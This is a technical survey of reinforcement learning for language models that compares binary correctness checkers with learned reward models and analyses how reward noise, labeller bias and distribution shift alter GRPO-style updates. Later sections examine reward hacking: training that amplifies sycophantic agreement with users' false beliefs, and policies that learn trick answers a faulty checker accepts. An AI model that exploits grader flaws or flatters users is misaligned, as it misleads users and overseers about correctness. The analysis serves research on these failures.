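# Verifiable rewards and learned reward models: how noise, bias and non-stationarity differ when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

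## The two kinds of reward and the training update that uses them

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples to copy. The model produces an output, a reward function gives it a numerical score, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply this method to language models after the models have learned to predict text and imitate written answers. The language model is called the *policy*, which is a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt.

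The reward usually comes from one of two sources. For a maths problem or a programming task, a program can check the response and return a *verifiable reward* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A story or a piece of advice can't be checked this way, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a second model, the *learned reward model*, to predict those choices. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training mostly shapes style, while verifiable rewards raise performance in domains where a check exists. The training update is nearly the same in both cases. It uses the reward as given, so any error in the reward directly affects the policy.

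In each training step, the training program draws a prompt from a dataset, and the policy generates several responses to it, sampling each word with some randomness. Each response is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*. The reward function scores every rollout. The program compares each score with a *baseline*, roughly the expected score for that prompt, and changes the policy's parameters to make above-baseline rollouts more probable and below-baseline rollouts less so. It then draws new rollouts from the updated policy. Many set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the starting model and apply a *KL penalty* when the policy moves away from it, though Lambert notes that many runs with verifiable rewards have switched the penalty off.

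### Checking an answer

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes a correctness check as a fixed function $z = f(x, y, a)$ of the prompt $x$, the response $y$ and a reference answer $a$. For maths, the function finds the final answer in the response, compares it with the reference, and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs a test suite and returns 1 if every test passes. The check scores each response on its own, and a 1 means the same thing on every prompt.

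Most of the problems arise in finding the final answer in the response and comparing it with the reference. If the reference is 0.5 and the response ends "so the probability is one half", a crude matcher returns 0 for a correct answer. The method works best when answers are short and come in a predictable form, but many questions don't have such answers. In the exam questions that Su and colleagues analysed, only 60.3% of the maths problems and 45.4% of the questions drawn from many subjects had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. Reference answers in their school maths test set average between 34 and 54 words, depending on the level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH, two standard maths benchmarks.

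### Fitting a score to preferences

A learned reward model starts from pairs. Labellers see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ depends only on the gap:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

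Labellers split evenly when the gap is 0, 73% of them choose the higher-scoring response when it is 1, and 88% do when it is 2. Developers typically build the scoring model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then training the model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs. If the score is a linear function of fixed features, minimising this loss is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

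The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the fit, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 1.3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and might belong to the best response on one prompt and the worst on another. The scale of the scores is more constrained, because doubling every difference would change the predicted percentages.

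A decent checker therefore gives exactly the right reward to most responses and a completely wrong one to a few, while a reward model's scores are slightly off for nearly all responses and badly off for some.

### Judges and rubrics

Much current practice falls between these two. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade responses. In the common evaluation format that Lambert describes, the judge receives a question and two answers and outputs a winner or a tie. The result is a preference label produced by a model instead of a human.

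A judge model works more like a correctness check when it is given a reference answer. Su and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to output 1 or 0 for whether a response matched the expert's answer. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 on maths and above 0.88 on the other subjects. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Agreement between two language models does not establish that either is right. Su and colleagues also tried a soft reward, which uses the probability the judge assigns to its verdict and so takes values between 0 and 1. The choice of judge affected the trained policy, which scored 62.7% on maths with an off-the-shelf 72-billion-parameter judge and 58.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

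In rubric grading, the judge checks the response against a list of criteria, often written for the particular prompt ("names the drug interaction", "gives the maximum dose"), and the score is the sum of the criteria met. Each criterion resembles a small correctness check, but a language model still decides whether the response meets it.

Whether a task has an outside standard of correctness is a separate question from whether its grader is a fixed rule or a trained model. A judge with a reference answer has an outside standard but is also a trained model, so it can fail to recognize an equivalent answer, as a matcher can, and respond to phrasing, as a reward model can. When a paper calls a reward "verifiable", it means that the task has an outside standard, but it's often unclear whether the grader is a rule or a trained model.

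### From reward to update

The goal is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to move them:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient of its logarithm is the parameter change that would make $y$ more likely, and the reward scales that change. In practice, the training program estimates the expectation by averaging over a few rollouts.

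Used raw, this is a very jumpy estimate. Suppose a reward model gives every response to some prompt a score near 10. Each sampled response then gets a strong push upwards, good or bad, and the useful information sits in small differences between large pushes. Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ removes the common part, and it does so without changing the expected update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b(x)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b(x)\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

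The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so subtracting $b$ from the reward does not change the average update, as long as $b$ does not depend on the response being scored. The reward after this subtraction and any rescaling is called the *advantage*.

Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, meets that condition by using the average reward of the *other* rollouts in a group of $G$:

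$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, gives the formula as

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

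and motivates it by the comparative nature of reward models, which also learn from responses to the same question. The group mean includes $r_i$ itself, so strictly speaking it breaks the condition on baselines. That turns out to be harmless. As the second form of the RLOO formula shows, $r_i - \bar r$ is just the RLOO advantage times $(G-1)/G$, a slightly smaller step in the same direction. Dividing by $s$ is a more consequential choice, because it gives groups with tiny and with large spreads the same overall weight.

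In a group of eight rollouts with three correct, the mean reward is 0.375. The squared deviations add up to 1.875, and dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.518. Under GRPO, each correct response gets $0.625/0.518 = +1.21$ and each wrong one gets $-0.375/0.518 = -0.72$. RLOO gives +0.71 and −0.43. Papers differ on whether to divide by seven or by eight. *SPPO* (2026) starts from the sample version, while *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the population version, which would give +1.29 and −0.77. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a check for the sample version. The squared advantages add up to $G-1$ in any group whose rewards are not all equal, and here $3 \times 1.21^2 + 5 \times 0.72^2$ is 7, up to rounding.

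Now suppose a reward model has scored the eight responses. The mean is 1.3 and the sample standard deviation 0.548.

| Score | Score minus mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | +0.8 | +0.91 | +1.46 |
| 1.7 | +0.4 | +0.46 | +0.73 |
| 1.6 | +0.3 | +0.34 | +0.55 |
| 1.4 | +0.1 | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.46 | −0.73 |
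| 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.14 | −1.83 |

The binary reward sorts the group into two classes and treats all responses in a class alike. The learned scores rank all eight responses, so the policy moves slightly more towards the response scored 1.7 than towards the one scored 1.6, whether or not the 0.1 gap reflects a real difference in quality.

### What people mean by noise

Papers on this subject use "noise" for at least three different things, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

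**Chance in sampling.** Even with a perfect checker, rewards vary because each group is a small sample of the policy's responses. If a policy solves a problem 37.5% of the time, groups of eight will contain three correct answers on average, but the group mean has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625/8} \approx 0.17$, and about one group in 43 will contain no correct answer. The same correct response gets an advantage of +1.21 in a group with two other successes and +2.47 if it is the only success. Lambert identifies small samples of rollouts as the main source of variance in policy-gradient training, and says that rewards of 0 and 1 make the variance worse than closely clustered scores do. More rollouts and a good baseline reduce it.

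**Disagreement among labellers** enters earlier, when people choose between responses, and affects only learned rewards. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the items. Ties probably account for part of that, since *ResponseRank* (2025) counts 26.3% of the dataset's annotations as ties, and a tie from one expert differs only slightly from a mild preference from the other. Jha also gives a stricter count that excludes ties. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats this as a lower bound, because unanimous items are the easy ones.

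Other datasets show higher agreement partly because some annotations were removed, so an agreement figure means little without the filtering rule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found weighted kappas of 0.268 for the unfiltered annotations of MultiPref and 0.389 for those of a similar dataset, HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2* (2024) had raised agreement on helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.706 by keeping only the three annotations closest to each other and adding human reviews. For its successor, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.890 after also removing pairs on which even the three closest annotators were far apart.

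People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

If labellers vary randomly around a shared opinion, more comparisons will recover that opinion. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such chance disagreement, since it predicts a split vote whenever two scores are close. But Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements by hand and found that more than 75% involved things like verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. These are differences of taste rather than chance. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers and 40% prefer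 the shorter. The fitted model will score the longer answer about 0.4 higher for every reader, and more data will only make that estimate more precise. Ghafouri and colleagues report another bias. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, so their inconsistency does not cancel in the average.

**Errors of the reward itself.** Once developers have fitted and frozen a reward model, labellers play no further part in scoring, and the model gives the same response the same score every time. The remaining error is the gap between the training reward, which the policy receives, and the *true reward*, which an error-free grader would give. A binary reward can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a wrong response that earns the reward, and a *false negative* is a correct response that does not. Youden's index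 combines the two error rates by subtracting the share of wrong responses a checker accepts from the share of correct responses it accepts. With real-valued scores, the nearest equivalent is a worse response that outscores a better one.

For training, it matters more whether an error is random or systematic. An error is *random* if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the prompt or the response. An example is a checker that flips 10% of its verdicts at random, regardless of the text. An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the prompt or response, such as format, length or wording. A systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can learn to produce the property that triggers it. Strictly, a deterministic checker or a frozen reward model never makes random errors, because its output is a function of the text. Treating its errors as random is a good approximation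 as long as the triggers are scattered and the policy does not learn to produce them. A judge that samples its verdict can grade the same response differently on two tries. Setting its sampling temperature to 0 removes most of that randomness but leaves the systematic errors unchanged.

A single error also affects the other advantages in its group. If the checker misses one of the three correct answers in the earlier group of eight, the mean reward drops to 0.25 and the advantages of the other two correct answers rise from +1.21 to +1.62. The missed answer gets −0.54 instead of +1.21, so the update pushes the probability of a correct response down instead of up. If the 1.6 in the group with real-valued scores should have been 1.3, the error distorts the sizes of the advantages. That response's GRPO advantage is too high by about 0.48, and the others are off by at most 0.11.

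### What changes as training proceeds

*Non-stationarity* is a loose word as well, and it covers changes with quite different causes.

Sometimes the reward function changes during training. Developers may collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and refit the reward model, after which an identical response gets a different score. Preference comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so the new scores can sit at a different level even if the ranking is unchanged. A baseline carried over from the old model would then be wrong for every response, while a mean taken within the new group would shift with the scores. Correctness checkers also change when someone repairs a parser or adds a test, but they stay fixed in most runs.

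A fixed reward can also become less accurate because the policy's outputs have changed. Say a checker accepts half of the wrong answers written in one peculiar format and 1% of all other wrong answers. If 2% of the policy's wrong answers use the format, the false-positive rate is about 2%. If training raises that share to 60%, the same checker has a false-positive rate of about 30%. Liu and colleagues describe the same danger for learned rewards, where a policy that drifts far from its starting point may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. They give this as the reason for the KL penalty. A fixed reward can also become more accurate, for example when the policy learns to put its final answer in the place the checker searches and so receives fewer false negatives.

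The last kind occurs even when the rewards contain no errors, and it affects verifiable and learned rewards alike. As the policy improves, its expected reward on a given prompt rises. When it solves a problem three times in eight, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.625. When it solves the problem seven times in eight, the advantage should be only 0.125, and a baseline still set at 0.375 would make it five times too large. RLOO and GRPO avoid this by computing a new baseline from each group. Methods that train a separate *value function*, a model that predicts the expected reward, have to keep refitting it because, as Lambert notes, its targets come from the current policy's rollouts and change as the policy does. With a binary reward, the expected reward can rise only to 1, where every rollout is correct and all advantages are zero. A learned score has no such ceiling and can keep rising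 after the responses stop improving.

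## Mathematical analysis of how reward errors change learning

Random errors in a binary reward are the easiest to analyse, because two numbers describe them. Call the false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$. A wrong response then earns $\rho^+$ on average, and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$. With $r^*$ for the true reward and $\tilde r$ for the observed one, a single line covers both cases:

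$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Here $J$ is Youden's index, which has nothing to do with the expected reward $J(\theta)$ in the policy-gradient formula. The group mean has the expected value $\rho^+ + J\,\bar r^*$, so subtracting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_i - \bar{\tilde r}] = J\,(r^*_i - \bar r^*)$$

The constant $\rho^+$ cancels, and the errors shrink the clean signal to $J$ times its size. A checker that accepts 95% of correct responses and 45% of wrong ones therefore gives the same average signal as one that accepts 50% of correct responses and no wrong ones.

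### The gap between good and bad answers

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the effect. Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $m$. The checker then accepts a share $q = \rho^+ + Jm$ of the policy's responses, and in a large group the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. On average, the advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$.

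To get from this gap to a learning curve, Rad and colleagues treat the policy as a choice between a good and a bad answer, and take steps so small that training becomes a smooth curve in time. With $\eta$ for the learning rate, the success rate changes at the speed

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,m^2(1-m)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, the success rate rises towards 1. If $J$ is 0, the success rate has no average trend and the policy drifts with sampling noise. If $J$ is negative, the success rate falls towards 0. If $m$ starts at 0, it stays there under any checker, because the policy never samples a correct response to reinforce.

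Take a checker that accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, and a policy that is right half the time. $J$ is 0.8, the checker accepts half of all responses, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the gap is 1.6. An error-free checker would give 2.0, so the errors cost a fifth of the signal. On prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, the same checker costs much more:

| Policy's success rate | Gap without errors | Gap with errors | Share kept |
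|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.60 | 80% |
| 10% or 90% | 3.33 | 2.08 | 62% |
| 1% or 99% | 10.05 | 2.58 | 26% |

Without reward errors, $\sigma$ shrinks as the responses become alike, so dividing by $\sigma$ boosts the few that differ. Errors keep $\sigma$ large, which removes most of that boost.

Rad and colleagues describe the case of positive $J$ as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. They estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That estimate leaves out the change in $\sigma$, and their equation implies a longer delay near the end of training. With the example checker, where $1/J$ is only 1.25, going from 50% wrong answers to 1% takes 2.3 times as long as with an error-free checker, and going from 50% to 0.1% takes 6.1 times as long. False negatives cause this late delay, because they make the share of wrong answers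 eventually fall as $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$.

Early in training on hard problems, however, false positives do more harm than false negatives. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, the starting model solved about 12.8% of problems. At that rate, a checker with $J=0.3$ gives a gap of 1.56 if all its errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. After training, the model solved 16.0% of problems with false negatives only and 14.6% with false positives only.

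### Stopping early, penalties and clipping

Runs with and without reward errors reach the same endpoint only if training continues indefinitely. If the number of steps is fixed, a run slowed by errors finishes with lower accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation makes up for this, using two small Qwen models trained on school maths problems with planted errors. The accuracy gap persisted. But the extra computation went into more rollouts per prompt, which make each step's average more precise without lengthening the run, so the finding doesn't contradict the equation. It does mean that developers can't count on larger groups of rollouts to recover the lost accuracy.

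A KL penalty changes the endpoint itself. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors then lead to a strictly lower final success rate, however long training lasts. If $m_0$ is the reference model's success rate on a prompt and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, each round of optimisation produces a new success rate with

$$\log\frac{m_{k+1}}{1-m_{k+1}} = \log\frac{m_0}{1-m_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(m_k)}$$

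The last term is the effect of the reward, and errors weaken it but not the penalty. For a reference model that is right half the time and a strong penalty of $\beta = 2$, the recursion settles at 76% accuracy with an error-free checker and 70% with the example checker. Rad and colleagues also find an intermediate equilibrium under a KL penalty, and in their equation it moves to full accuracy as $\beta$ goes to 0. The two papers therefore agree, and "rate, not fate" applies to runs without the penalty.

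The effect of clipping is harder to assess. GRPO programs often reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates, and stop rewarding further change once the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one leaves an interval such as 0.8 to 1.28. Rad and colleagues show that for very small steps, clipping affects only terms of second order in the step size, but practical runs may take larger steps. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that turning clipping back on in a short test raised the accuracy of a model trained on noisy rewards without correction by about 6 points.

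The assumption most likely to fail is that checker errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight rollouts for the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. In the extreme case of a wrong reference answer, the checker rejects every correct response to that prompt and may accept some wrong ones, so $J$ is zero or negative for that prompt even if it averages 0.9 over the dataset. The equation predicts that the policy will unlearn the right answer wherever $J$ is negative. Training on other prompts may outweigh this, but the equation models each prompt separately and leaves out that effect. The survey also reports a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had their rewards flipped, whereas an overall $J$ of 0.4 would predict only slower learning.

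### Flipping a whole group and flipping single rollouts

Correlated errors are not always worse than independent ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyse a checker that occasionally inverts all the rewards in a group, turning each $r_i$ into $1-r_i$. The mean becomes $1-\bar r$, so every deviation from the mean changes sign, while the standard deviation stays the same. The inversion therefore negates every advantage exactly. If it happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

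$$(1-p)\,A_i + p\,(-A_i) = (1-2p)\,A_i$$

In a group with three correct responses out of eight, a flip probability of 0.2 shrinks the average advantage of correct responses from +1.21 to +0.72 and that of incorrect responses from −0.72 to −0.43. The identity also holds for non-binary rewards, such as the share of unit tests passed, which Plesner and colleagues used.

If the checker instead flips each rollout's reward separately, with the same probability $p$, the expected reward of each rollout is still $p + (1-2p)r_i$. The expected advantage differs from the whole-group case, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's observed rewards, which depends on which rewards were flipped. With $p = 0.2$, a correct response keeps on average 61% of its clean advantage in a group with three correct responses, but only 48% if it is the only correct one. Whole-group flips leave 60%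 in both cases.

The two kinds of flip differ more in groups where every response is wrong. A whole-group flip changes all eight rewards from zero to one, so the advantages stay at zero. Single-rollout flips at $p = 0.2$ produce a mixture of ones and zeros in 83% of such groups, and the resulting policy updates are based on errors alone. These updates average to zero but add variance, which may help explain why single-rollout flips did more harm than whole-group flips in Plesner and colleagues' planted-error runs.

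The identity holds only for an update without clipping, and only if every reward in the group can be flipped. Plesner and colleagues gave −0.25 to responses without a code block and never flipped that penalty, so their policy received a useful signal about format even at $p = 0.5$. Outside the clipping interval, the expected objective has an extra term that pulls the policy back towards the interval. Adam, the optimiser they used, complicates this further by rescaling gradients according to their history. The checker also draws new random flips each time a prompt appears, whereas a wrong answer key produces the same error every time.

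Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but it follows from their algebra that this experiment cannot show whether false positives or false negatives do more damage. In each group, one random decision turned all the passes into failures with probability $a$, and another turned all the failures into passes with probability $b$. If neither occurs, the advantages are clean, and if both occur, they change sign. If only one occurs, all rewards are equal and the group has no effect. The probabilities of these three outcomes stay the same when $a$ and $b$ are swapped.

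### Correcting for known error rates

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the first equation of this section for the true reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

The average of $\hat r$ over the checker's errors equals $r^*$. With the example checker, an accepted response gets 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction. Their forward correction reweights the terms of the policy gradient and needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejected. They found that both corrections beat uncorrected training, and that the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

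GRPO's normalisation undoes the backward correction. Subtracting a constant from all rewards and dividing them by another leaves the standardised advantages unchanged, as El Mansouri and colleagues point out. They therefore replace the observed standard deviation with an estimate of the clean one, which they get by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that the errors add. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but skips the division, needs no such repair. Its corrected advantage is

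$$\hat r_i - \bar{\hat r} = \frac{\tilde r_i - \bar{\tilde r}}{J}$$

El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts in their experiments, so $J$ is a single number and the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant. The direction of the reward signal was already right on average before the correction. A developer could get the same update without knowing the error rates by raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty.

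With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0% on GSM8K, while training with error-free rewards reached only 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. An overly strong penalty or too low a learning rate in the error-free run would also explain the result.

They also tried the method on learned reward models, using a threshold to convert the scores to 0 or 1. To estimate the error rates, they set aside about 1,500 GSM8K problems and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers. With Dr. GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points on maths and by up to 1.5 points on code. Estimating error rates this way assumes that the reward model scores altered reference answers as it scores the policy's own mistakes, and that this remains true as the policy changes.

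The evidence for GRPO is weaker. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction and 79.1% with it. A control run that applied the backward correction and then normalised in the usual way scored 72.8%, although by El Mansouri and colleagues' argument this should be equivalent to no correction. If equivalent procedures can differ by 3.7 points, the 2.6-point gain may be due to chance.

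All these corrections require a positive $J$ and errors that depend only on whether the response is correct. They also become less reliable as $J$ approaches 0. At $J = 0.1$, the correction multiplies both the signal and the sampling noise by ten.

### Errors in learned scores

Two error rates can't describe a learned reward model. Write its score as

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

where $u$ is the true utility of response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $e$ is the error. Any part of $e$ that all responses to a prompt share drops out with the baseline. The rest favours some responses over others, and the policy can learn to produce the favoured ones.

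Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make this exact for training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best possible policy under that objective reweights the starting policy $\pi_0$ by the exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

Let $g$ be any property of a response, for example 1 if it agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. Its average under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting the old average gives their first theorem:

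$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

When the penalty is strong, the right-hand side is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)/\beta$, which is the sum of $\mathrm{Cov}(g,u)/\beta$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(g,e)/\beta$. A harmful property, for which $\mathrm{Cov}(g,u)$ is negative, therefore becomes more common if $\mathrm{Cov}(g,e)$ is positive and larger in magnitude.

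Training can amplify a small bias in this way. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them. The score gap is then $\log 1.5 \approx 0.4$, as in the earlier example of longer answers. If the two kinds of answer differ in no other way, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. A policy that agreed with the user 30% of the time before training will do so 39% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 76% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$.

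Stronger optimisation can even reverse the direction of the change. Suppose correcting answers all score 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the remaining 1% score 1.5. Agreement then scores worse on average, and training at $\beta = 1$ makes it rarer. At $\beta = 0.2$ agreement becomes more common, because training multiplies the weight of the high-scoring 1% by $e^{1.5/0.2}$, or about 1,800, relative to correcting answers. Someone who tested the reward model by comparing average scores would have wrongly predicted that agreement would become rarer at $\beta = 0.2$ too.

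Shapira and colleagues then trace the score gap to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create it. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If the reward model can represent the labellers' preferences exactly, agreement gets the higher average score precisely when this average is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most pairs and still score lower on average. For example, if they get 55% of the votes on nine pairs out of ten but only 5% on the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11, and the reward model favours correction. A second theorem gives the same conclusion for a model that cannot fit the preferences exactly, as long as the labellers' bias exceeds a bound set by the fitting error.

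These theorems assume unlimited preference data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. They don't describe how the policy changes during training, or how clipping and small groups affect those changes. To test the predicted direction, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers also sampled several ordinary answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Taking more samples increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. This experiment selected among finished answers instead of training the model, but the theory makes an analogous prediction for both.

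### Reward models outside their training data

The score can also be wrong when the labels are unbiased. Developers fit a reward model to responses from an early policy, then use it to score responses from a changed one. This is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to correct outputs stays the same. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* (2025) explains overoptimisation in these terms.

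Covariate shift does little harm if the model family contains the true utility function and the training data are plentiful and varied, because the best fit is then correct for both old and new responses. It causes trouble when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that it cannot represent the true function. The best fit is then a compromise that depends on which responses were in the training data.

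Suppose that the utility of an answer depends only on its length $\ell$, in hundreds of words, as $u = \ell - \ell^2/4$. Let the reward model be a straight line in $\ell$, fitted by least squares to the true utilities of the training responses. If the lengths of these responses are spread evenly around an average $\bar\ell$, the slope of the line is $1 - \bar\ell/2$. For responses averaging 100 words, the slope is +0.5, and longer answers within that range usually are better. A policy trained on this reward learns to write longer answers. True utility peaks at 200 words, returns to its 100-word value at 300, and drops to zero at 400, while the training reward keeps rising by 0.5 per hundred words. A line fitted to responses averaging 300 words would have a slope of −0.5 and would therefore reward shorter answers.

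One remedy is to refit the reward model with *importance weights*. The weight on each old comparison is the probability that the current policy would produce its two responses, divided by the probability that the policy that wrote them would. The refitted model is then the best compromise for the current policy's outputs, and refitting needs no new labels. But when the two policies differ a lot, the weights vary so much that a few comparisons carry nearly all the weight. Reweighting also can't show that 400 words is too many if the old data contain no answers longer than 200 words.

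This account and Shapira and colleagues' theorems describe different faults, which can occur together. Biased labels skew the scores even on the responses that labellers saw. Collecting more labels of the same kind from the current policy would help under covariate shift, but it would not correct this skew, because the new labels would have the same bias. In both cases the error depends on the response, and $J$ is uninformative.

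### Exploitable errors in a checker

A correctness checker's errors can also depend on the response, and then "rate, not fate" no longer holds. Suppose a policy solves a hard prompt 1% of the time and writes a trick answer 5% of the time, and the checker's only error is that it always accepts the trick. At the start it accepts 5 of every 99 wrong responses, so $J$ is 0.95, and the equation for random errors predicts that the success rate will climb to 1. But the checker rewards the trick as much as a correct answer. As the trick makes up more of the wrong answers, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ falls towards 0.

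Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such false positives gain on correct answers. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct response, and a policy that follows the exact gradient of the expected reward. Let $a$ be the share of responses the checker accepts and $h$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the parameter changes that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. Then

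$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{1-h} = a(1-a)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The last term is never negative and grows with $h$, so training tends to reinforce false positives more strongly as they become more common. The dot product can have either sign. It is positive if the change that moves the policy from rejected to correct responses also favours false positives over correct ones, as it might when both require a confident, well-formatted final answer.

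For a single prompt and a policy with one adjustable parameter for each of the three kinds of response, the bracket comes to $2h - 1$. The share of false positives among accepted responses then grows only if it is already more than half. In the example it is five sixths, so training favors the trick over the correct answer. On an easy prompt that the policy solves 50% of the time, training would favor the correct answer over the same trick. A real language model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, which can make the problem worse. A trick phrase that works everywhere is reinforced on every prompt, while reinforcing the correct answer to one question does little to help the model answer the next.

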